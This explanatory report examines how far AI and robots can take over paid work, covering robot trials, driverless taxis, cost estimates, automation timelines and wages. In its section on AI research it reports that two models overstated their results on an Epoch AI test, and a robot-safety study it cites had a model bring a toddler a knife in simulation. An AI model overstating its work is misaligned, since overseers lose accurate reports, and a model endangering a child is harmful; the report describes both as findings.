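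Results on real robots vary greatly with the precision a task requires. In an independent test in September, GPT-6 Astra controlled a real robot arm without robot-specific training. It put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in only 2 of 20, according to Huxiu. The puzzle task requires more precision because the block can be several centimetres off target and still land in the bowl.

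*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared Astra with conventional robot software on a real two-armed robot. In the harder of two object-selection tests, Astra succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts and the conventional software in 30 per cent. Each Astra attempt cost about $5. Toropov's company, Toloka, sells data and testing to AI developers. The result fits the simulated tests that Wallstreetcn describes, where general-purpose models beat specialised robot models at following instructions and understanding space. But all four general-purpose models in those tests did worse than a specialised model at opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. One of the four recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly until the researchers told it to hold the handles.

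*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (Playground, 2026) reports that the best general-purpose model fully finishes one in ten of RoboDojo's hardest real-robot tasks. That is far below the scores in simulation, but the simulated tasks are different, so the gap doesn't only reflect the added difficulty of working in the real world.

It is easy to read too much into Anthropic's experiments with a robot dog. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight researchers with no robotics expertise split into two teams, one with Claude and one without, and tried to program the dog to fetch a beach ball. In *Project Fetch* (2026), Ilie, Freeman and Troy had Claude Opus 4.7 do the programming alone. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, Opus 4.7 averaged under ten minutes, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without it.

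Those tasks included connecting to the dog's camera and writing software to detect the ball. They are computer work involving a robot, and the speed-up resembles what AI has achieved in other programming. Opus 4.7 got the dog behind the ball and knocked it towards the start, but with too little control to bring it all the way back. People using a hand controller had brought the ball back after some practice, by watching it and correcting each nudge. The human teams' programs had also failed, though a researcher with more robotics experience wrote one that worked.

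### Homes, warehouses and factories

Machines already do a lot of physical work in places that engineers can arrange to suit them. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in the world's factories at the end of 2024. Most of them repeat programmed movements on parts that arrive in the same place every time. Humanoid robots have begun with similar work. The company Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina.

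RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports figures from the start-up Physical Intelligence, whose model ran a robot at a commercial laundry without human help 92 per cent of the time. At that rate, a person would have to help for about 38 minutes in an eight-hour shift. The same model packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse, or about one every 22 seconds. The company is reporting on its own product, but the figures come from businesses handling real stock.

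Homes are harder still, because every kitchen is different and people are moving around in it. When the company 1X began taking orders for its household humanoid, NEO, in October 2025, it offered customers a remote human operator for chores the robot hadn't learned. A person still does those chores, though from another building, so they aren't fully automated.

### Driverless taxis

Taxi driving is the clearest case of a physical job that machines have taken over in some places. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and other cities.

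Driving suits automation better than housework does, because a kitchen robot has to handle nearly everything around it, while a car has to avoid contact. A self-driving car company can also map the streets in advance and decline trips outside the mapped area. A robot can't stop safely halfway through lifting a patient, but a car often can when its software can't work out what to do.

People still support Waymo's driverless cars. When a car can't interpret a scene, it sends a question to a remote worker, who gives advice while the software keeps driving. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and many of the cars stopped at junctions. Waymo said the cars had sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog built up. Other workers clean, charge and repair the cars, and close doors that passengers leave open.

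Whether a driverless taxi saves labour depends on how many people are needed to support it. Cruise had about 1.5 operations workers for each car in 2023, The New York Times reported, so it had replaced each driver with more than one other worker. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Waymo's figure leaves out cleaners and mechanics, so it isn't directly comparable with Cruise's, but remote help at that level costs very little per ride.

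### Care, small children and a broken oven

Care work combines tasks that AI can already do with tasks that no robot has come close to doing. Software can help a care worker write up visits, remind people to take their tablets and watch for changes in their health. But the worker also helps a frail man out of the bath, which means supporting a shifting weight on a wet floor and noticing when he winces. None of the ten tasks in Artificial Analysis's test involves touching a person.

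A model that shows sound judgement in conversation may also fail when it controls a robot. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, both as written descriptions and with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always responded safely to the written descriptions, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. A small model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the 30 per cent rate does not predict how often this would happen in a real nursery. But it is a good reason not to treat a model's written answers as proof that it could safely look after a child.

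Teaching young children divides in a similar way. AI can plan a lesson, read a story aloud and adapt an exercise to a child who is stuck, but it can't take a class to the toilet or separate two children who are fighting. Someone has to be there to do those things whenever children are in the building. So AI could take over much of a teacher's preparation without reducing the number of adults a classroom needs. Some parents would also want a person there no matter what AI could do.

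Skilled repair looks different because its most expensive part may be the thinking. If the restaurant's oven stops heating, an AI could probably work out the likely fault from the error code and a few photographs, then order the part. A person would still have to pull the oven out, loosen a seized screw without snapping it, and reach behind a panel by feel. That work is much harder than fitting the puzzle piece, which Astra managed in 2 of 20 attempts. For now, the more likely change is that a less experienced technician does the repair while an AI gives instructions through a phone.

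### What an hour of robot work costs

Suppose a robot could do a cleaner's job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median pay of American janitors and cleaners at about $17 an hour in May 2024. 1X launched NEO at $20,000. Assume that it lasts three years, works 2,000 hours a year and needs upkeep worth a fifth of its price each year. Assume also that it needs human help 8 per cent of the time, as the laundry robot did, and that the helper earns a cleaner's wage. An hour of its time then costs:

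- $3.33 for the machine ($20,000 ÷ 6,000 hours);
- $2.00 for upkeep ($4,000 ÷ 2,000 hours);
- $1.36 for supervision (8 per cent of $17).

The total is $6.69, well under half the cleaner's wage. This leaves out electricity, which is cheap, and assumes the software runs on the robot at no extra charge. It also assumes the robot cleans as fast and as well as a person, which no robot yet does.

| Change to the assumptions | Cost of matching an hour of a person's work |
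|---|---|
| None | $6.69 |
| The robot lasts one year | $13.36 |
| The robot costs $60,000, with upkeep in proportion | $17.36 |
| One person supervises each robot all the time | $22.33 |
| The robot works at a quarter of a person's speed | $26.76 |
| A leading general-purpose model controls the robot | About $237 |

The last row uses Playground's estimate that each completed task on RoboDojo's hardest real-robot set takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing, or $230 an hour. With that kind of controller, the price of the robot barely affects the hourly cost. Even if the robot worked as fast as a person, the cost of computing would have to fall by more than 95 per cent before the robot was cheaper than the cleaner.

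A higher success rate alone wouldn't fix this. Playground predicts that if recent progress continues for a year, fewer failures alone will let the best model finish nine in ten of those tasks, in about 3 minutes and for $12 each. At that rate, the model would still cost $240 an hour. It would be cheaper than the cleaner only on tasks that take the cleaner more than 42 minutes.

When the software is cheap, whether a robot costs less than a person depends on its speed and how much supervision it needs. The robot in the example breaks even at about 39 per cent of a person's speed. If it needs a full-time minder, it never breaks even, because the minder costs as much as the cleaner it would replace.

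### Fast progress or a long delay

The evidence for fast progress comes mainly from the last few months. Playground's index compares robot controllers by their odds of outscoring one another on the same test. By that measure, the best system improved 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026 and more than ninefold in the next three months. On five tests Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 25 to 43 per cent in those three months. General-purpose models now hold the top two places, ahead of every system built for robots.

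If general-purpose models can control robots well, the data shortage matters less, because those models have learned about objects and space from other sources. Williams expects engineers to use Astra to build simulated environments and training data, which would also help specialised robot models. Once one robot has learned to load a dishwasher, its owner can copy the skill to every robot of the same design.

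Playground makes money by evaluating robots, and it projects a year of progress from only three months. Ilie and colleagues wrote in June that Claude's progress with the robot dog came from general improvement, without any concerted effort on robotics. Playground believes the labs have since begun training models specifically for robots, because GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 do much better than their coding scores predict. If so, the recent jump may not continue, since a first serious effort often brings large gains that later efforts can't repeat. At the slower pace of the past two years, Playground's projection for the hardest tasks falls from nine in ten to about one in four.

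The record of past forecasts is also a reason to expect delay. Bhamidipaty and colleagues collected decades of predictions about household robots, including one from a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market was ten years away. In 2005 a South Korean minister expected every household in the country to have a robot by 2020. But those forecasters had nothing like Astra, and the same researchers think there is growing evidence that household robots are now coming.

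Driverless taxis are a better guide, because they eventually worked. Google began its project in 2009, and public rides without a driver began eleven years later. Engineers spent most of that time on rare situations rather than ordinary driving. Household robots could take a similarly long time to get from an impressive demonstration to only one mishap in 4,000 dishes. They might get there faster if general-purpose models handle rare situations better than the driving software of the 2010s did. Nobody has yet published the evidence that would settle this, such as breakage and injury rates over months of unsupervised work in ordinary homes.

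Even reliable robots would take time to spread. Replacing a tenth of the American jobs that people can't do from home would take nearly 10 million robots, at one per job. The world's factories installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, so supplying that many at the same rate would take the world's entire output for eighteen years. Half as many would be enough if each robot worked two shifts, and manufacturers could expand production, since the world already builds around 90 million motor vehicles a year. But they would need new factories, which investors are unlikely to fund before robots can do tasks such as loading a washing machine.

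## Estimating when the remaining gap could close

The remaining gap is the paid tasks that people still do better than any AI system, or more cheaply at the same quality. As of December 2026, it includes most hands-on care and repair, most open-ended office work, and more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Published estimates of when the gap, or a large part of it, will close range from before 2030 to 2116.

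Forecasters get these dates by extending a trend in test scores, by modelling how much AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, or by asking people what they expect. The dates differ partly because forecasters disagree about the future and partly because they are predicting different milestones.

### Time horizons

The best-known trend comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models independently of the companies that make them. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model can complete with a given probability. Its researchers time skilled professionals on more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then have an AI agent attempt each task six times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, they fit a logistic curve to the results, which can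 be written as

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is eight hours and *b* is 1. The curve then gives the model an 80 per cent chance on a two-hour task, but a 99 per cent chance only on tasks of about five minutes. An employer who can't check the work cares more about the five minutes than the eight hours.

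Failures also cluster on particular tasks. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on a third, had mixed results on another third, and failed every time on the rest, where running it again would not have helped.

Horizons then grew quickly. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a horizon of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, with a margin of error from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had already noted in January that even its enlarged set had few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. The May update was still the last one logged when Metavert checked in October, so the series has no figure for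 GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.2.

The trend has predicted horizons fairly well, and its main error was underestimating how fast they would grow. METR's original paper, in March 2025, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, horizons would have grown from GPT-5's level to about 5.6 hours by May 2026, when METR was already reaching its 16-hour measurement limit.

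A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. If the trend continues, AI would reach month-long tasks around May 2028 at seven months per doubling, or in the summer of 2027 at four months, which is nearer the recent pace. The effect on jobs by then is harder to predict. METR warns that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work, since they come with full instructions, a computer can score them, and they rarely involve other people. The people who set the human times also lacked an experienced employee's background, so a two-hour task here is one that would take a new hire two hours.

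METR found similar exponential growth in several other fields but expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If some kind of work has a horizon a thousand times shorter than software's, it is ten doublings behind. At the rates above, that is a modest delay of three to six years, provided growth in that field is exponential. METR found no sign of a slowdown in the software data, but the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential, so the data couldn't have revealed a coming plateau.

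### Extending the Remote Labor Index

Time horizons don't suit the Remote Labor Index because success on it doesn't fall as projects get longer, so a forecaster has to extrapolate the scores instead. The top score rose from 2.5 per cent to 41.3 per cent in just over a year. Hinchcliffe puts the historical pace at roughly one doubling every three months and doubts that anyone can safely project it to 2030. That pace can't last until the summer of 2027, because two more doublings would take the score to 165 per cent, above the maximum of 100.

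Converting the scores to log-odds avoids this problem. The odds are the number of successes per failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the score. A score of 50 per cent has log-odds of 0. Going from 2.5 to 5 per cent, which doubles the success rate, is the same distance on this scale as going from 95 to 97.5 per cent, which halves the failure rate. A line on this scale can rise for ever without the score passing 100 per cent.

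| Date | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | 2.5% | −3.66 |
| Early July 2026 | 15.8% | −1.67 |
| 9 November 2026 | 41.3% | −0.35 |
| Target | 90% | 2.20 |
| Target | 99% | 4.60 |

The log-odds rose by 3.31 in the 375 days between the first score and the last, or about 0.27 a month. Reaching 90 per cent would require a rise of 2.55 from the last score, which would take a little over nine months at that pace. Reaching 99 per cent would require a rise of 4.95 from the last score, which would take about eighteen months.

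| Assumption | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Average pace since October 2025 | August 2027 | May 2028 |
| Pace from October 2025 to July 2026 | September 2027 | July 2028 |
| Pace from July to November 2026 | July 2027 | March 2028 |
| The first score was unluckily low and should have been 5% | November 2027 | October 2028 |

The July score is also slightly uncertain. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, initially reported it as 16.1 per cent. According to The Decoder, the testers had evaluated only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. The difference is too small to change the estimated dates much.

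Changes in the test conditions look like a more serious problem. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first models had an hour per project, and Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that they had a budget of $30. By July the limits were 24 hours and $50 to $150, and a second AI was criticising the work. Some of the rise must come from these changes. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored under 4 per cent even after the testers had extended the time limit and installed more software. A line that starts from the best score of February 2026, 4.17 per cent, reaches 90 per cent in July 2027, so leaving out the one-hour tests makes the forecast earlier, if anything.

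The dates are surprisingly stable, but they depend on a straight line in log-odds, which assumes that the same improvements will work on the hardest projects as on the easier ones. If a fifth of the projects instead need something today's approach can't supply, such as reliably judging how a piece of music sounds, the score will level off at 80 per cent. The three scores so far fit a curve with that ceiling almost as well as they fit one that rises to 100 per cent, and on the lower curve AI never reaches 90 per cent.

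A score of 99 per cent may also be unattainable because of how the work is scored. To pass, the AI's work must be at least as good as what one professional delivered, and another competent professional would presumably fail that comparison sometimes. The judges also disagree at times, with Scale Labs reporting 94.4 per cent agreement among them.

The projects also leave out much remote work. They come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, and Scale Labs excluded work that needs direct contact with clients, such as tutoring and customer service, and work whose results take months to judge. Brand and Burnham add that judges had to be able to assess the output by looking or listening, which is why so much of it is multimedia. The projects would therefore include few tasks like the accountant's tax returns, and they couldn't include her phone call to the restaurant owner.

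AI can come close to the maximum score on a test such as GDPval while the jobs the test draws on largely remain. The top GDPval score, counting ties, rose from 47.6 per cent in September 2025 to 74 per cent for GPT-5.2 Pro by February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham. They expected that even AI with near-perfect scores on such tests would change how people work, with more time spent planning, delegating and checking, rather than replace whole occupations. It is reasonable to read August 2027 as the date by which AI could do nearly all self-contained freelance projects of a certain kind, which would be a large change for the people who sell them.

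### AI that speeds up AI research

Extending a trend line assumes that progress will continue at the same pace. The pace may rise if AI does part of the research that improves AI, so some forecasters model this feedback loop. They estimate how much of the research AI can do, how much faster the rest then goes, and how much harder each further improvement is to find. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions a METR researcher's model of this kind for estimating when AI research could be almost fully automated.

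How much AI speeds up research depends on the steps it can't do. If AI does half the steps of a research project instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the project takes half as long. If AI does 90 per cent of the steps, the project takes a tenth as long, and at 99 per cent a hundredth. Most of the speed-up therefore comes from automating the last few steps, and if 10 per cent of the steps can't be automated, the speed-up is limited to tenfold. Waiting for a training run to finish counts as one of these steps.

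METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* is the best evidence that the loop has started. With access to the company's internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. But an estimate from internal data is better evidence than researchers' impressions of their own speed. In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they used AI, but believed it had made them 20 per cent faster.

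A doubled pace can mean very different things for the remaining gap. Imagine that the gap equals eight years of progress at the old pace:

- if the pace stays doubled, the gap closes in four years;
- if the pace doubles again each time a quarter of the gap closes, it takes less than two;
- if the pace returns to normal after the first quarter, because the remaining tasks need robots or slow real-world trials, it takes seven.

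METR's estimate is compatible with all of these. It covers well-specified tasks, and nobody has shown that progress on the others has doubled too.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46 per cent of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents did much better at monitoring training runs (79 per cent) than at writing the code that serves models to customers (25 per cent). Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so these aren't percentages of all research. The figures can also understate progress, since people give harder tasks to an agent they have come to trust.

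The rise from 23 to 46 per cent in seven months is about 0.15 a month on the log-odds scale, a little over half the pace on the Remote Labor Index. If the rise continued at 0.15 a month, the success rate would reach 90 per cent in early 2028. That fits OpenAI's target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, although running a research programme takes more than succeeding at nine in ten short tasks.

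The number of hours that agents work is less informative. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's research starts compounding on itself*, reports that OpenAI's coding agents log 3.1 workdays for each human workday. That would quadruple the company's effective staff if agents did useful work at the human rate, but an agent can spend a day on an approach that a good researcher would abandon within a few hours.

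AI seems weakest at choosing the approach. In October, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* described a test that asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The models had thousands of dollars to spend on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew of the human method, so their results don't show whether they would have thought of it themselves.

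This result comes from one method and four models, so it doesn't establish a permanent limit. But the results from OpenAI and Epoch AI are consistent with each other. Agents now do a large share of research tasks, while people still supply most of the judgement about which tasks are worth doing. The feedback loop could produce much more progress even if agents do only their current share, because cheaper and faster experiments help people test more ideas. It is unclear whether the loop could close the whole gap unless agents also supply that judgement.

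This method has the least track record of the three. I. J. Good described machines that design better machines in 1959, but researchers had no such feedback loop to measure until the last year or two.

### Asking people

Surveys gather information that trend data don't include, such as what researchers expect from methods they haven't published. Surveyors usually describe a milestone, ask each person how likely it is to be reached by certain years or in what year its probability will reach certain levels, and combine the answers. This works if the respondents know something relevant and understand the milestone in the same way.

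The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers are a reason to doubt the second condition. The table shows the year by which the chance reaches 50 per cent, based on the researchers' combined answers.

| Survey | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Machines can carry out every occupation better and more cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

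The two milestones should fall at about the same time, but the 2023 dates are 69 years apart. The survey team assigned researchers to one question or the other at random, so differences between the two groups can't explain the gap. The most likely explanation is that those asked about occupations first had to consider particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. People give later dates when they have just pictured a specific job than when they are asked about "tasks" in the abstract. Those asked about occupations may also have considered whether hospitals would let machines do the job, although the question was only about whether machines could do it.

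The wording of the question also affects the forecasts. In 2016, respondents gave later dates when asked for the probability by a given year than when asked for the year that matched a given probability. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for occupations moved by 48 years. AI improved a good deal in that time, but a considered view of the next century shouldn't change that much in a year. These surveys are now best read as a record of past opinion and a reminder to word such questions carefully.

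The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent panel forecast when AI would reach a much more precise milestone, beating 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

Both dates assume that the milestone comes this century. If a forecaster thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of that, and that half of that chance falls before 2050, her overall probability of the milestone by 2050 is 30 per cent. So the medians are, if anything, earlier than the panel's unconditional view. But the panel might give earlier dates now. The institute polled it in April and May 2026, when the best score on the Remote Labor Index was about 4 per cent, and before the wave of mathematical results and the first general-purpose models that could control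 a robot well.

Good forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress before. In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave AI an average 2.3 per cent chance of performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems did so in July 2025. We can't infer from one miss how wrong similar forecasters are about 2047, and AI tends to surprise people most on tests with clear answers. Still, the miss is some reason to give earlier dates more weight than the medians alone would justify.

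People inside AI companies expect much faster progress than people outside. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap*, from October 2026, reports that 91 per cent of the staff who responded expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differ mainly about how fast it will improve. Anthropic's staff have seen unreleased models. They also often joined because they expected rapid progress, and many will be richer if they are right. It is hard to say how much each of these contributes to the 91 per cent.

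Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, would have said earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason is how quickly AI progressed in mathematics. He argues that if AI research resembles mathematics, AI's abilities should rise just as suddenly there, and then in other fields.

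AI research partly resembles mathematics, because a training run gives a clear score that lets a model learn from trial and error. But each trial may take days of computing, while a proof checker takes seconds. The researcher Ege Erdil emphasizes that difference. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Erdil doubted that automating researchers would be enough for runaway progress, because better methods come from experiments and experiments need compute. In a debate that Patel hosted on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median of 2040 for full automation.

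In February, Anson Ho of Epoch AI tried to hand over the research tasks in his own job to AI, and Hong and colleagues report that it failed all of them. He still forecast that this would no longer be true by the end of the decade.

### Why the last tasks might take longest

A model that can do 90 per cent of paid tasks might be close to doing all of them or barely halfway there, depending on how hard the other 10 per cent are.

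The most developed argument for a long delay is about data. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy in which AI gets better at a task by training on data about that task, and the data comes from somebody doing the work. For each task, the output is

(labour productivity × hours of labour) + (capital productivity × capital)

where capital means the machines, including the computers that run AI. Only the productivity of capital depends on data. A firm uses whichever of the two is cheaper for the task. As data builds up, capital becomes the cheaper choice for more tasks, and workers in effect train their replacements. Each extra piece of data helps less than the one before.

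In the simplest version of the model, whether automation reaches every task depends on how easily buyers can substitute one output for another. If they need some of everything, as a hospital needs both scans and nurses, money keeps flowing to the tasks machines do poorly, so data accumulates there and machines eventually take over. If buyers can substitute easily, capital may concentrate in tasks that already have plenty of data, and people can keep doing the others indefinitely.

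Even where automation does become complete, the last tasks are automated slowly. Farboodi and colleagues show that, with the amount of capital held fixed, the share of tasks done by people shrinks as a power law in time. If the share after *t* years were 1/*t*, for example, it would be 10 per cent after 10 years, 5 per cent after 20 and 1 per cent after 100. If it halved every year instead, it would be below 1 per cent in seven years. Machines could do the tasks that people still do in that long tail, but too inefficiently to be worth using at the going price of compute.

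The model contains two counterarguments. First, data from one task can help automate another, and Farboodi and colleagues find that if such spillovers link every task to every other, directly or through a chain, automation becomes complete in the long run regardless of what buyers can substitute. Automation may still stay in a well-connected core of industries for a long time before it reaches the rest. Second, if firms reinvest the proceeds in more machines, capital is no longer fixed, as the model assumes, and growth becomes explosive.

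Outside the model, it is unclear how strong the spillovers are. Developers of general-purpose models are betting that they are very strong. GPT-6 Astra put blocks in bowls with a real robot arm without robot-specific training, and Fable 5.2 programmed Mollick's keyboard without public instructions to copy. Companies are also collecting the missing data directly. Farboodi and colleagues cite press reports of virtual offices, with an email inbox and a messaging system, where AI can practise a whole white-collar job, and of plans to train on recordings of professionals at work.

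The data argument gives good reason to expect that work that leaves a digital trace will be automated first. It is less persuasive about a delay of decades, because how long the remaining work takes to automate depends on spillovers that nobody has measured.

Unreliability could delay the automation of tasks that AI can already do some of the time. In the time-horizon example above, the model had a 50 per cent chance of completing eight-hour tasks and a 99 per cent chance of completing five-minute ones. The 99 per cent horizon would need between six and seven more doublings to reach eight hours, which would take nearly four years at seven months each. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate to those it measures, but it has too few short tasks to check this. An employer can use AI for these tasks sooner by having a person or another AI check the work, if checking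 is much cheaper than doing the task.

Robots also take time to manufacture. Better software could make existing designs useful sooner and help engineers design factories, but millions of machines would still have to be built and delivered.

Compute and energy limit how widely a capable system can be used. OpenAI says its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a 250-day working year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *36.9 percent of wage and salary workers could work at home* gives the share of American employees whose jobs allow remote work, which is roughly 57 million people. Giving each of them that much AI would cost about $34 trillion a year, roughly the output of the whole American economy, and there are nowhere near enough chips or power stations to do it.

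Few jobs need as much AI as research at OpenAI, and AI prices are falling. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 at a lower price than its predecessor, and it produces output up to 30 per cent faster. The price would have to drop by nearly 90 per cent to go from $600,000 to the average American wage of about $68,000. That looks like a delay of a few years if costs keep falling quickly, though data centres and power supplies would still have to grow to meet demand.

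### Disagreements about facts and about definitions

Set side by side, the forecasts differ as much in what they are about as in when they expect it.

| Forecast | Made | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index, extended in log-odds | November 2026 | 90% of a set of freelance projects | August 2027 |
| OpenAI's target | October 2025 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
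| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050 (median) |
| AI Impacts, tasks | 2023 | AI can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 (50% chance) |
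| AI Impacts, occupations | 2023 | AI can carry out every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 (50% chance) |

The 69 years between the two AI Impacts dates are almost entirely due to wording. The gap between the Remote Labor Index line and the Forecasting Research Institute's medians is partly due to definition, because a person can expect AI to complete nearly any freelance project by 2028 and still think that the last few desk occupations will take twenty years. The institute's milestone requires every occupation it covers to qualify, so a single one in which AI does only 85 per cent of the useful tasks would delay it.

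Patel and the institute's panel, by contrast, forecast fairly similar milestones but put them some twenty years apart. They disagree about facts, though the disagreement may have already narrowed, since the panel answered before most of the results that changed Patel's mind. Patel and Erdil looked at the same results in the same month, but they disagree about whether AI that is superb at mathematics can improve itself without a matching increase in compute, and about how soon ability in fields where answers can be checked will carry over to other fields. Some of the ten years between their forecasts may instead be the time it takes to build robots, since full automation also includes physical work.

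New evidence could narrow the factual disputes quite soon. If a new model, tested on a human training method it had never seen, recovered most of the gain instead of 15 per cent, Patel's date would look much more likely. If the Remote Labor Index stalled near 80 per cent while budgets and models kept growing, the case for a long tail would be stronger. Hong found in November that no model yet met the standard for an employee at Epoch AI. The tasks there are ordinary enough that a pass would be hard to dismiss.

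## Working out what happens to wages if AI can do every task

If AI and robots could do every paid task at least as well as people, employers might still hire people who cost less than the machines. Wages would then depend on how much the machines cost and how far that cost falls as companies build more of them. Economists who accept that AI could do every task predict anything from soaring pay to wages too low to live on.

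### What comparative advantage guarantees

Suppose an AI with a cooking robot can produce 100 reports or 50 meals in an hour, and a person can produce 1 report or 2 meals. The AI has an absolute advantage in both, but it gives up two reports for every meal it cooks, while the person gives up only half a report, so the person should cook. Her two meals save the AI 0.04 hours, which is enough time for it to write four reports. She would have written only one report in the hour she spent cooking.

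The same figures limit her pay, because no employer will pay more for her two meals than the same meals would cost using the AI. The most she can earn in an hour is 0.04 times the price of an AI-hour, which is $0.40 if an AI-hour costs $10 and $80 if it costs $2,000.

At either price, her comparative advantage is in cooking. The principle guarantees that she and the AI produce more by dividing the work this way, but it doesn't guarantee her a living wage. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes this objection to commentators who cite comparative advantage as a reason not to worry.

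The 40 cents she earns for an hour of cooking would buy more than it does today, since AI would make many things cheap. At $10 per AI-hour, a report costs 10 cents, so she could buy four. But her rent and the ingredients depend on land and energy, which AI also needs and which may not get cheaper.

She also takes up space while she works. Suppose the kitchen rents for $1 an hour. The AI needs it for only 0.04 hours to make two meals, so its total cost, including the kitchen, is 44 cents. She needs it for a full hour to make the same two meals, which costs $1 before wages, so she couldn't get the job even if she worked for nothing. Horses lost their work in much the same way, when it became worth less than the cost of keeping them. *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (Byrnes, 2025) compares people in such an economy to a moody seven-year-old whom an office would pay to keep out.

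### Whether scarce computing could keep wages high

The $80 wage depends on AI time staying expensive. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024), the economics writer Noah Smith thinks it might. He imagines an amount of compute that could either provide a medical appointment worth $1,000 or do electrical engineering worth $2,000. A human doctor can only provide an appointment worth $200, but she keeps her job because using the compute for medicine would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering. Smith adds that the argument still holds if computing gets cheaper, because people will bid more for AI's time as it makes society richer.

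The usual reply is that companies can build more computers. If an AI-hour rents for $2,000 and costs $10 to supply, investors can make large profits by adding capacity, and they will keep adding it until the price falls. As AI-hours multiply, their owners also have to sell them for less valuable uses. For example, once there is enough compute for all the engineering worth $2,000 an hour, the next AI-hour is sold for use in medicine.

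Byrnes describes this as a race between demand for AI labour and the supply of chips and robots. Past experience supports either outcome. When populations grew, people found new things to do and labour kept its value, but when demand for a manufactured product grew, producers usually learned to make it more cheaply. Byrnes expects the price of AI labour to end up low. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh also treat expensive compute as temporary. In their model, owners of compute earn very high returns during a shortage until investment brings those returns down to the level of other capital, which may take a long time.

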